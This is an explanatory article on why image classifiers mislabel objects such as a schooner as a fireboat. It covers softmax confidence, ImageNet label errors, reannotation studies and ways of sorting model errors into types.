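# Why image models misclassify schooners and similar objects

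## How an image model arrives at a label and a confidence score

An image classifier, or image model, takes in a photograph and returns a name for what it shows, usually with a percentage. Most of the names are right, but some of the wrong ones are puzzling because the object is in plain view, the percentage is high and nobody has tampered with the picture.

In an invented example, an image model is given a photograph of a schooner in a harbour, with the spray of a fountain rising behind its masts, and labels it "fireboat" with high confidence. The numbers given for this example below are also invented. A schooner is a sailing vessel with two or more masts that all carry fore-and-aft sails, which hang along the length of the hull; the front mast is generally shorter than the mainmast. A fireboat is a motor vessel with pumps and nozzles for fighting fires. Real models make a similar error.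 *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that several widely used models label many pictures of fountains "fireboat". Jets of water appear in the training photographs of both classes, and more often in those of fireboats.

### Training on labelled images

A modern image model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled photographs, not by writing rules about masts or sails. They run the network on a photograph, compare its output with the photograph's label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have given that label a higher score. They repeat this many times over the whole collection. Anything in the photographs that helps predict the label can affect the weights. This includes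 the water, sky and quay as well as the rig and hull, because the procedure doesn't specify which of these belong to the schooner.

Most of the research on such errors uses the image collection ImageNet-1k. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation images (50 per class) for measuring accuracy (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meanings, and include 120 breeds of dog. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorts most of the classes into groups whose members an untrained person might confuse. Its group of ships and boats has 15 members, including schooner, fireboat, pirate ship and yawl (another two-masted sailing boat). Although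 the collection is old, accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the figure that papers on visual recognition report most often, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

ImageNet's builders started with the name of each class and searched for photographs to match, instead of gathering photographs and asking people to name them. They entered the class's WordNet synonyms into several image search engines, along with longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then showed the results and a definition of the class to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers marked the images that contained the object, and the builders kept those that a convincing majority had marked.

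Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out what this procedure left out. The workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. Someone who checked the candidates for "schooner" answered only whether a schooner was there, unaware that "yawl" was also on the list. In effect the search query fixed the label, and each image got exactly one, whatever else it showed. (About 12% of the validation labels are wrong, by the count of Volkov and colleagues.)

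A model trained on ImageNet-1k in the ordinary way has a closed vocabulary. It must give every picture one of the same 1,000 labels, even if the object shown is not among them.

### From logits to a percentage

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit. In the usual design the earlier layers reduce the image to a list of features, numbers that each respond to some visual pattern, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Neuhaus and colleagues write the logit of class $k$ for an image $x$ as

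$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Suppose one feature responds to arcs of white water and has a large positive weight for "fireboat". It then raises the fireboat logit whenever such an arc is in the picture, whether or not a fireboat is there too.

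Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into shares of 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The exponential makes every share positive, and the division makes the shares add up to one. The label is the class with the largest share, and the confidence is normally that share. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty across the training images. The standard penalty for one image, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the recorded label's share. If the recorded label is "schooner", the penalty is 0.29 when that class gets 75% and 3.0 when it gets 5%.

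In a plainer photograph of the same schooner, on grey water with no spray and nothing else in view, the logits might be 5.0 for "schooner" and 3.9 for "fireboat". The ratio of their softmax scores depends only on the difference between the logits. Here the difference is 1.1, so the ratio is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3 to 1. If these were the only two classes, the model would return "schooner" with a confidence score of about 75%.

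Adding classes to the list changes the percentages but not the odds between two classes. If each of the other 998 classes has a logit of −3, each takes a negligible share, but together they take 20% of the total. That leaves 60% for "schooner" and 20% for "fireboat", so the odds are still 3 to 1. Odds are therefore better for explaining why one name beat another. The percentage measures how a class scored against the other names on the list. Calibration is the separate question of whether answers given at 75% are right three times out of four.

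Researchers grade a model on images that it did not train on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these images for which the model's label matches the recorded one. If a photograph shows a schooner moored beside a fireboat, both labels are true, but only the recorded one counts as correct. Multi-label accuracy accepts any label that is valid for the image. Tsipras and colleagues collected new labels for 10,000 validation images and found that 2,156 of them showed objects from two or more classes. Top-1 accuracy on those images was roughly 10% lower for every model they tested. The gap almost disappeared when they scored the same predictions by multi-label accuracy, so most of it came from the scoring method.

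### Three kinds of model

A supervised image classifier is trained on labeled images and outputs one score, called a logit, for each name on a fixed list. To add a class, its developers have to collect examples and train the network again.

A vision-language model gets its list of names after training. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Each training step takes 32,768 of these pairs and adjusts the weights so that each image's arrow turns towards the arrow of its own text and away from those of the other 32,767 texts.

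To classify a photograph, the user supplies the names and puts each one into a template such as "a photo of a schooner". The cosine similarity between image and text, which is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, then does the work of a logit. *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the formula for $N$ names:

$$p(y=i\mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}_j)/\tau)}$$

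Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding of the image, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th name, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, but dividing by it may not multiply the similarities by more than 100. At that limit, very small differences in similarity have a large effect on the probabilities. For example, invented similarities of 0.300 for "schooner" and 0.289 for "fireboat" become 30.0 and 28.9. The difference is again 1.1, so the ratio of the probabilities is 3 to 1, as before.

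The list is still closed, though anyone can rewrite it in a minute without new training. A bare class name can be ambiguous, however, because a schooner is also a glass for beer or sherry. CLIP's developers met the same problem in ImageNet. Even so, in 2021 CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised classifier.

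A multimodal large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots that accept pictures, writes its answer as free text. It applies a softmax to candidates for the next fragment of text, not to 1,000 logits for 1,000 classes, so a percentage in its answer is also generated text and cannot be used as a classifier's confidence score. The answer must also be converted into a class name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of asking for one. In the first, the model describes the object freely, and a text encoder finds the nearest name on the ImageNet list. In the second, the model chooses among four options. In the third, the prompt lists all 1,000 names and asks the model to pick one, but it sometimes answers with a name that is not on the list.

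Four-option questions overstate the models' accuracy, which dropped by 10 to 15% when the wrong options were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one instead of random classes. For example, "schooner, teapot, violin or zebra?" is easier than "schooner, yawl, fireboat or pirate ship?" A user trying to reproduce an error should know which kind of question the system was given.

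Kisel and colleagues tested models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs with newly checked labels, using multi-label scoring. Accuracy was 90.0% for the supervised classifier EVA-02, 87.1% for SigLIP 2 (the best vision-language model they tried), and 82.4% for the multimodal model GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current systems.

### Object, context and class frequency

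To find out why "fireboat" won, one has to split the difference between two logits into parts that can have separate causes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, do this with Bayes' theorem, the rule that combines how common a class is with how well it accounts for the evidence. They treat an image as the product of core features, which belong to the class, and attributes such as the background, which do not. Write $o$ for the appearance of the object and $c$ for the context, meaning everything else in the image. For the class schooner ($s$) against any rival ($r$), a simplified version of their decomposition reads

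$$\ln\frac{P(s\mid x)}{P(r\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o\mid r)} + \ln\frac{P(c\mid s)}{P(c\mid r)} + \ln\frac{P(s)}{P(r)}$$

The left side is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of schooner against the rival, here fireboat. The right side has three terms. The first is the evidence from the object, meaning how much more often schooners look like this than fireboats do. The second is the evidence from the context, meaning how much more often this setting occurs with schooners than with fireboats. The third is the log ratio of the class frequencies in the training images. A positive term favours "schooner", and a negative term favours the rival.

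The formula is relevant to real models trained with the cross-entropy penalty. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that the softmax shares of such a network estimate $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image. The difference between two logits therefore estimates the left side of the formula.

In the base case, the schooner on grey water, the two classes are equally common in training and grey water is equally common in photographs of both. The context and frequency terms are therefore zero, and the whole 1.1 comes from the object. The label changes to "fireboat" once the other two terms add up to less than −1.1. Spray alone is enough if it is more than about three times as common in photographs of fireboats as in photographs of schooners. Class frequency could not change the label by itself in a model trained only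 on ImageNet-1k. The largest class in that dataset has 1,300 training images and the smallest has 732, so the magnitude of the frequency term is at most $\ln(1300/732)$, or about 0.57. Class sizes can be far more uneven in collections from the open web.

The simple sum assumes that object and context are independent given the class. Among photographs of schooners, the vessel's appearance must carry no information about its location. This is often false. A schooner with its sails down is usually in harbour, so bare masts and a quay tend to appear together, and a sum that adds a term for each counts some of the same evidence twice. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the context term depend on the object's appearance, and assume independence only among the attributes. Their version is more accurate, but its terms are much harder to estimate.

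Real networks only approximate the formula. Menon and colleagues note that the estimated probabilities are often inaccurate in practice, and a network does not compute the three terms separately, so any feature can mix information about the hull and the spray. Still, Neuhaus and colleagues could isolate a component of the fireboat logit that responds mainly to water jets. For CLIP, the frequency term is less clear because it depends on how often a word appeared in the captions, and CLIP's developers evened out those frequencies by taking at most 20,000 pairs per search query. A multimodal language model has no pair of class logits to compare, so the formula can help in choosing what to test but yields no number.

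A model that ignored everything except the object would perform worse, as long as new images resemble the training images. Imagine 1,000 harbour photographs that all contain spray and are so hazy that the rig is invisible. Of these, 900 show fireboats and 100 show schooners, the same proportions as in training. A model that answers "fireboat" every time is right 900 times. A model that disregards spray and frequency can only guess, and is right about 500 times. In general, always picking the class with the highest $P(y\mid x)$ produces the fewest errors, and that probability includes all three terms. Neuhaus and colleagues remark that people also use context to become surer of what they see.

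This policy mislabels the 100 schooners, and the argument for accepting those errors depends on two conditions. The first is that every image counts equally. If every class should count equally instead, however rare it is, Menon and colleagues show that the best rule leaves out the frequency term. The second is that the images in use resemble those in training. If the model were moved to a port with a fountain and a fleet of schooners, so that the proportions were reversed, the policy that was right 900 times in 1,000 would be wrong 900 times. Such a difference between the images in training and those in use is called a distribution shift.

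*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses "adversarial example" for an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Other works, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), reserve the term for a natural image to which someone has made a small, carefully computed change. The harbour photograph fits neither definition. Its wrong label is a benign misclassification, which is an error on an ordinary image that nobody altered or staged to fool the model.

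## Checking whether the label or the model is wrong

A model's answer counts as an error when it differs from the label someone gave the image, so the label needs checking before anyone looks for a cause. The label may be wrong, the image may also show the thing the model named, the definitions of the two classes may overlap, or the object's correct name may be missing from the model's list of classes. Anyone who looks carefully at the image and knows something about the object can check for these problems without access to the model.

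### Schooner, yawl, ketch and ship

The check is quick for the harbour photograph because masts and sails look nothing like pumps and nozzles. It would take longer if the model's label had been "yawl". Schooners, ketches and yawls can all have two masts with fore-and-aft sails, and they differ in where the masts stand.

- On a two-masted schooner, the front mast is the shorter one, or the two are equally tall.
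- On a ketch, the front mast is the taller one. The shorter mast, called the mizzen, stands ahead of the rudder post, the shaft that turns the rudder.
- On a yawl, the front mast is also the taller one, but the mizzen stands behind the rudder post and is usually much smaller.

A photograph from the side usually shows which mast is shorter, which distinguishes a schooner from a ketch or a yawl. Telling a ketch from a yawl is harder because the hull and the water often hide the rudder post. ImageNet-1k has a class for yawls but none for ketches, so a model limited to those classes cannot label a ketch correctly, and "yawl" is about the best label available.

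Caption writers make the same kind of mistake. In October 1966, the history magazine American Heritage printed William Rimmer's painting of a rescue at sea with a caption that called the rescue vessel a schooner. Readers replied that it was a ship, which strictly means a vessel with square sails (sails that hang across the hull) on three or more masts. One reader listed the sails it was carrying. The editors accepted the correction and printed engravings of both rigs, according to the magazine's *A Ship By Any Other Name*.

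They also admitted a second error, which only two correspondents had caught. The caption gave the vessel's name as Shanunga, following the gallery where the painting hung, but the artist had painted "Chenanga" on the vessel itself. Many ImageNet labels likewise came from a search query rather than from the picture. Because the caption called the vessel in Rimmer's painting a schooner, a model scored against it would have been marked wrong for recognising the square rig.

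### Earlier counts of wrong labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three faults in the ImageNet labels. Some images show several equally prominent objects, but the label names only one. Other labels look plausible until one sees the other available classes, such as "quill" for a feather boa. Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are indistinguishable in the photographs.

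To get better labels, Beyer and colleagues had a set of models propose names for each image and asked five people to judge up to eight of these names side by side. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with none. The raters saw only about half of the validation set, because the original label was kept wherever all the models agreed with it, so any error the models shared with the original label would have gone uncorrected.

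The same work shows that agreement with a label can also be misleading. Most ImageNet photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid names at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time in this class, but two strong models matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which of these objects ImageNet tends to record. Yet Tsipras and colleagues found that, in nearly a third of the images with several objects, the recorded label did not name what annotators considered the main object.

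A cheaper way to find bad labels is to let a model nominate them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rank images by a margin. For an image $x$ with recorded class $i$ it is

$$m(x) = \hat p_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} \hat p_j(x)$$

where $\hat p_j(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to class $j$ without having trained on that image. Suppose the recorded label is "schooner" and the model gives it 15%, against 80% for "yawl" (invented numbers). The margin is −0.65, which puts the image near the top of the list of suspects. Northcutt and colleagues first estimate how many labels in the collection are wrong, and then flag that many images, starting with the lowest margins.

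"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" flagged 5,440 images in ImageNet's validation set as possibly mislabeled and showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers. The workers could choose the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. A recorded label passed if at least three workers chose it alone, and 2,916 labels failed, about 6% of the validation set. Among the failures, a majority chose the model's label for 1,428 images, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The workers reached no majority on the other 598.

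The 6% is a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the model had not flagged. The recorded label stood in 2,524 of the 5,440 cases checked, or 46%. A flag from the model is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but it does not prove that the label is wrong.

### The 2026 reannotation

Volkov and colleagues re-examined all 50,000 validation images and published the result as ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, none of them an expert in the fine-grained classes. They mention geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs on the team, but nobody who sails.

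The annotators worked through related classes together, in 97 groups. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images, wrote a working definition of each class, and changed the name where it did not fit. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for instance, should contain spikes of grain, but nearly all its photographs show corn. The name of a class can be a poor guide to what a model learned from it, so anyone checking a "schooner" error should look at a sample of that class's training photographs.

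In each image, the annotators then drew a box around every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. An object detector, OWLv2, suggested up to five boxes. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, suggested 20 class names, each shown with example photographs. The annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions, and a "Not sure" button let them postpone a decision.

The labellers first tried to label everything visible. They gave this up because they could recognise some objects only by zooming in and using the surroundings, and the result depended on how hard each person looked. They later labelled only objects that a viewer notices at once.

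The annotators are going through the images a second time with the final guidelines. They now get suggested names from multimodal language models and object locations from a segmentation model called SAM 3. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes by the end of this pass. Their current counts are below, with percentages calculated from them.

| New labels for the image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
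| One label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, without the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues call roughly 12% of the original labels incorrect, which is the sum of the second, fourth and fifth rows. This includes the 3.8% of images for which no label on the list would have been right. The third and fourth rows make up the 33.3% of images with several labels, and in most of those the original label is correct but incomplete.

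The 33.3% figure depends heavily on procedure. Beyer and colleagues found 14.9% for the same images, and Tsipras and colleagues found 21.6% for their smaller sample. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their early attempt to label everything. Some of the extra labels also name the same object twice, such as "agaric" and "mushroom".

The paper does not discuss sailing vessels, but the annotations, the class definitions and a preview tool are public. If a disputed schooner image comes from the validation set, a reader can look up its new labels. They should still check the image against the rigging rules, since a team without specialists can confuse a yawl with a schooner as easily as the original workers could.

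Finding the source of a photograph sometimes settles the correct label when the image alone can't. One validation image was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the American sidewinder. The annotators ran a reverse image search, traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder". The same kind of search on a photograph of a schooner may turn up the vessel's name, and then a record of its rig.

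### What the new labels did to the scores

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one listed class. The table shows five of the models. The last column covers only the 2,763 images with one new label that differs from the original.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
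| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | vision-language | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

With the new labels, the multimodal models gained 5 to 6 percentage points and the supervised models gained at most 1.2. Part of every gain comes from easier marking, because the new labels accept any valid name. But easier marking would also have helped EVA-02, whose score hardly moved, so it doesn't fully explain the multimodal models' larger gains.

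EVA-02's answer differed from the original label on about 4,170 images. On about 1,400 of these, the original label was wrong and EVA-02's answer was among the new labels, so at least a third of its apparent errors were valid answers. Under the new labels, its number of correct answers rose by only about 24. It must therefore have lost nearly 1,400 correct answers on other images, where it had matched a label that the annotators rejected. EVA-02 learned from training labels that ImageNet's builders had collected in the same way as the original labels, and it seems to have learned some of their mistakes.

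When a strong classifier disagrees with an ImageNet label, one in three is a useful starting estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, but this estimate does not apply to every photograph. If the owner of the harbour picture knows the vessel, the label "schooner" is far less likely to be wrong.

Wrong labels also turn up in the test sets that other researchers built on ImageNet's list of classes. Volkov and colleagues estimated their number without relabelling the images, by using only those on which GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. One of these sets, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. On ordinary ImageNet images from the classes ImageNet-A uses, the two models' shared answer contradicted the new labels 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, it contradicted the recorded label on 14.80% of 3,541 images. If the two models make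 the same mistake equally often on both sets, the difference of 12.23 points must come from wrong labels, which amounts to 433 images. For ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places, the same calculation gives 436 wrong labels among 18,574 images.

Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds, but that is doubtful for ImageNet-A. Its photographs were selected because they are hard for classifiers, so two models may well share a mistake more often than they do on ordinary images, and some of the 433 labels could be right. The estimate is still reason enough to check a photograph from these sets before citing it as proof of a model's weakness.

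### When annotators review a disputed image

Even a careful second label can be wrong. Kisel and colleagues' March 2026 study of multimodal models as classifiers used an earlier round of this reannotation, which covered 625 of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o fell from 13.7 percentage points to 7.7.

They then sent 2,972 images whose original label the first round had rejected back to the annotators. For each image, the annotators saw the original label, the first-round label, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources.

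Among the images where GPT-4o disagreed with the first-round labels, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to the labels for 52.6% of those with one label and 49.5% of those with several. They found the first-round label completely wrong in about half of the disputed images with one label. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reviewed images rose from 34% to 55% only because the labels had changed.

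These were the hardest images in the collection, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens with ordinary photographs of boats. The annotators may also have leaned towards a confident-sounding name, even without knowing its source. With a newer model than GPT-4o, they might accept more of the disputed answers or reject different ones. They did not accept close to half of GPT-4o's disputed answers, which is a good reason not to let a model overrule a label by itself. The procedure is easy to copy on a small scale. Two people who know boats can look at the photograph and choose between "schooner", "yawl" and "fireboat" without being told which name came from the model.

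A multimodal model can also help show that the right name is missing from the list. When GPT-4o had to choose from all 1,000 class names, it gave an answer that was not on the list for 5.3% of all images, but for 16.4% of the images that showed no listed class. If asked an open question about a puzzling boat, such a model may answer "ketch", which a person can then check by looking at the masts.

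### Four outcomes

Beyer and colleagues also asked people to judge apparent errors. The raters could say that the model was wrong, that the label was incorrect or incomplete, or that they could not tell. Separating incorrect labels from incomplete ones gives four outcomes.

| What the check finds | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded label does not fit, and the model's answer does | Model right | The label is "schooner" and the answer "yawl"; the mizzen stands behind the rudder post |
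| Both names fit | Both right | The label is "schooner" and the answer "fireboat"; a fireboat is spraying water behind the schooner |
| The picture shows too little, or informed people disagree | Unclear | The label is "schooner" and the answer "yawl"; the camera faces the bow and the masts line up |
| The model's answer does not fit | Model wrong | The label is "schooner" and the answer "fireboat"; the spray comes from a fountain |

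If the model was right, the label needs correcting and there is no model error to explain. If both names fit, the fault lies in a scoring method that accepts only one. The same applies to classes whose definitions overlap. Kisel and colleagues treat a dozen pairs of classes as interchangeable, including "laptop" and "notebook computer" but not "schooner" and "yawl". An unclear case should stay out of the error count until someone finds another view of the vessel or the source of the photograph.

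A ketch is a hard case for the rule, because neither "schooner" nor "yawl" is right and the list has no better label. Volkov and colleagues exclude such images from scoring, while Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct. For tracing the cause of an error, it is more useful to record "model wrong" and note that the correct name was not available.

The harbour photograph also belongs under "model wrong" because the shorter mast is in front, the sails are fore-and-aft, both class names are on the list, and there is no fireboat in the picture.

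## Sorting an error by type

The harbour photograph has passed the label check, so "fireboat" is a real error, and the next step is to identify its type. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) sorts every mistake that a strong model made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs into four types.

### The four types

- In a fine-grained error, the model confuses two similar classes, one of which is in the picture. For example, it labels a wall clock "sundial".
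- In an out-of-vocabulary error, the picture shows something that has no class of its own, and the model gives the name of a similar thing that has one. One photograph with the recorded label "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, which is not an ImageNet class, and the model answers "hamster".
- In a spurious correlation, the object that the model names is absent, but things that usually accompany it are present. The model answers "desktop computer" for a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mouse with no computer in view.
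- In a non-prototypical error, the object belongs to its class but is an unusual example of it, and it resembles something else. The model labels an odd-looking stove "hamper".

By these definitions, a schooner labelled "yawl" is a fine-grained error and a ketch labelled "yawl" is an out-of-vocabulary error. A schooner that has lost both masts and is labelled "canoe" would be a non-prototypical error. The error on the harbour photograph looks like a spurious correlation, because the photograph shows spray but no fireboat.

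The third type is broader than its name suggests, because it also includes answers that aren't similar to the labelled object in meaning or appearance, even if nobody can identify a cue that might have misled the model. Vasudevan and colleagues add that some errors would fit more than one type.

### The 2022 expert review

The model was ViT-3B, a neural network with three billion weights. Its developers had trained it first on a much larger image collection and then on ImageNet-1k, where its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%. An earlier team of experts had judged the answers of about 70 models for the 20,000 photographs in the review and recorded which were valid. Scored against those multiple labels, ViT-3B was right 96.3% of the time and made 676 apparent mistakes.

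A panel of five reviewed all 676 cases. In 221 of them, ViT-3B had given an answer that no earlier model had, so nobody had judged it before. Each panellist voted on these answers, and the group discussed any case where the vote wasn't unanimous. To decide what a class contained, they looked through its validation photographs instead of relying on the dictionary definition. They also searched the web. In one case, the model had answered "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis, and ruled that the answer was right.

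For 140 of the 221 new answers, the panel either accepted the answer or found the recorded label wrong. A second pass over the remaining cases overturned more decisions. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were correct, unclear or due to bad labels, which left 378 real ones. The panel could see which answer was the model's and its softmax score. A blind review like Kisel and colleagues' is safer, since a high score may sway a panelist who is unsure.

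Of the 378 mistakes, 64.0% were fine-grained, 14.3% out-of-vocabulary, 13.8% spurious correlations and 7.9% non-prototypical. The panel also rated each mistake as major or minor, and judged 40.7% of them major. A major mistake is one that a person who knows the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. A minor one is subtler, such as confusing the kuvasz with the Great Pyrenees, a similar dog. "Yawl" for a schooner would probably be minor and "fireboat" major.

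The proportions were similar for a second model, Greedy Soups. Of its 249 mistakes, 69.1% were fine-grained and 12.9% spurious, and 35.7% were major. The proportions were also similar for 53 mistakes by ViT-3B on a newer test set, though a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. Both models date from 2022, so these proportions are at best a rough guide to what current systems get wrong.

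Vasudevan and colleagues looked for pairs of classes that the model repeatedly confused and found hardly any. The two most common pairs, one of lizards and one of lemurs, each appeared five times among 481 confusions, and most pairs appeared once or twice. Someone investigating a schooner error therefore can't expect to find it on a short list of known confusions.

People are still good judges of such errors. The best human labeller in an earlier study scored 99.0% on the object classes under the new labels, compared with 98.1% for ViT-3B and 98.8% for Greedy Soups. On animals and other organisms, the same person scored 95.4%, and both models scored higher. A boat owner who finds "fireboat" absurd therefore has good reason to trust that reaction, and more reason than someone who doubts a model's choice between two terriers.

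The team tested three more models on the photographs where ViT-3B had made a major error, to see which of these errors other models shared. They kept the 68 photographs on which at least three of the four models had made major errors, and named the set ImageNet-M. ViT-3B scores zero on it because the set includes only photographs it got wrong. Most older models, some of them far weaker overall, get between 10 and 25 right, and the best of the newer models in the 2022 tests got 42. The older models' scores partly reflect how the team chose the photographs, but they also show that several strong models can fail on a photograph that isn't hard for models in general.

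### Sorting errors with a program

Such a review needs trained people and a lot of time, and a second panel might sort the same errors differently. Peychev and colleagues therefore wrote a program to sort errors and ran it on those of 962 models. The program makes six checks in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies.

1. Overlapping classes. The program accepts an answer that means the same as the recorded label or includes it. "Tusker" is right for an African elephant, but "African elephant" is not right for a tusker, which might be a boar.
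2. Several objects. It accepts the name of any other object that experts have listed for the photograph.
3. Fine-grained error. Peychev and colleagues had sorted the classes by hand into 161 groups of between 2 and 31 members, leaving 74 classes in no group. If the answer and a valid label share a group, the error is fine-grained.
4. Out-of-vocabulary error. CLIP finds the ten training images that look most like the photograph. If none of their labels is in the same group as the model's answer, this check fails. Otherwise the program collects candidate names from the answer's group and from nearby entries in WordNet, many of which are not ImageNet classes, and CLIP picks the best match. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the error is out-of-vocabulary.
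5. Non-prototypical error. The program looks the photograph up in the list of images that the 2022 panel called non-prototypical.
6. Spurious correlation. From Beyer and colleagues' labels, the team extracted 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in more than one photograph and do not share a group. If the answer and a valid label form such a pair, the program blames a spurious correlation. This is how it explains the answer "ski" for a photograph of a ski mask and a mountain with no skis.

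The program classes any error it cannot explain as a "model failure". The first two checks remove problems with the labels. The other four look for mild errors before severe ones, so an error with two possible explanations gets the milder one.

The fourth check is the most complicated. One photograph, labelled "coral reef", shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish in front of a reef. The model predicts "rock beauty", a different fish. All ten similar training images show rock beauties, so the photograph contains a fish of roughly that kind, and CLIP then gives its highest score to a name that isn't an ImageNet class. Another photograph is labelled "barrow", and the model predicts "shopping basket". CLIP's highest-scoring name is "shopping cart", which is an ImageNet class, so the check fails.

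The fifth check looks for the image on the panel's list of 36 instead of examining what the picture shows, so the program cannot recognise an unusual schooner in a new photograph.

The third check matters most for schooners. The group of ships and boats consists of aircraft carrier, canoe, catamaran, container ship, fireboat, gondola, lifeboat, liner, pirate ship, schooner, speedboat, submarine, trimaran, wreck and yawl. If the label is "schooner", the program counts a prediction of any of the other 14, even "submarine", as a fine-grained error.

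The program would therefore classify the harbour error as fine-grained, although the spray makes it look like a spurious correlation. Running the sixth check first would not correct this, because its list leaves out pairs from the same group, so the program could not attribute "fireboat" to context however much spray the image contained.

### How well the program agrees with the panel

Peychev and colleagues ran the program on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes and compared the result with the panel's.

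| Type | Panel | Program | Same errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Unexplained | – | 62 | – |

They report that the program's labels matched the panel's on 73.1% of the errors it could explain. Nearly all of those matches are fine-grained errors. Of the 52 errors the panel labeled spurious correlations, the program gave only 7 the same label. It labeled 10 fine-grained and 12 out-of-vocabulary, and left 23 unexplained. If the program had picked its 31 spurious correlations at random from the 378 mistakes, about four would have matched the panel's.

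Peychev and colleagues rechecked the 85 errors that the program and the panel had sorted differently, and clearly preferred the panel's choice for only 32. This result favours the program, but they were judging their own program, and many of the other cases probably have no single right answer. The program is more useful for comparing hundreds of models than for explaining an error on one photograph. It applies the same rules to every model, so its biases are at least consistent.

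The program explains a larger share of the errors made by more accurate models. For the best models, it can explain up to 85% of the errors that remain under multi-label scoring. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately hard photographs, it explains at most half of the errors.

### Animals and artefacts

How common each type of error is depends on the subject. Peychev and colleagues separate the 410 classes of organisms, mostly animals, from the 522 classes of artefacts, which are man-made objects such as boats. Fine-grained errors account for up to 88% of a model's errors on organisms but no more than 50% on artefacts. Spurious correlations account for up to 15% of the best models' errors on artefacts, and that share rises as models become more accurate. The share for organisms is much smaller and roughly constant.

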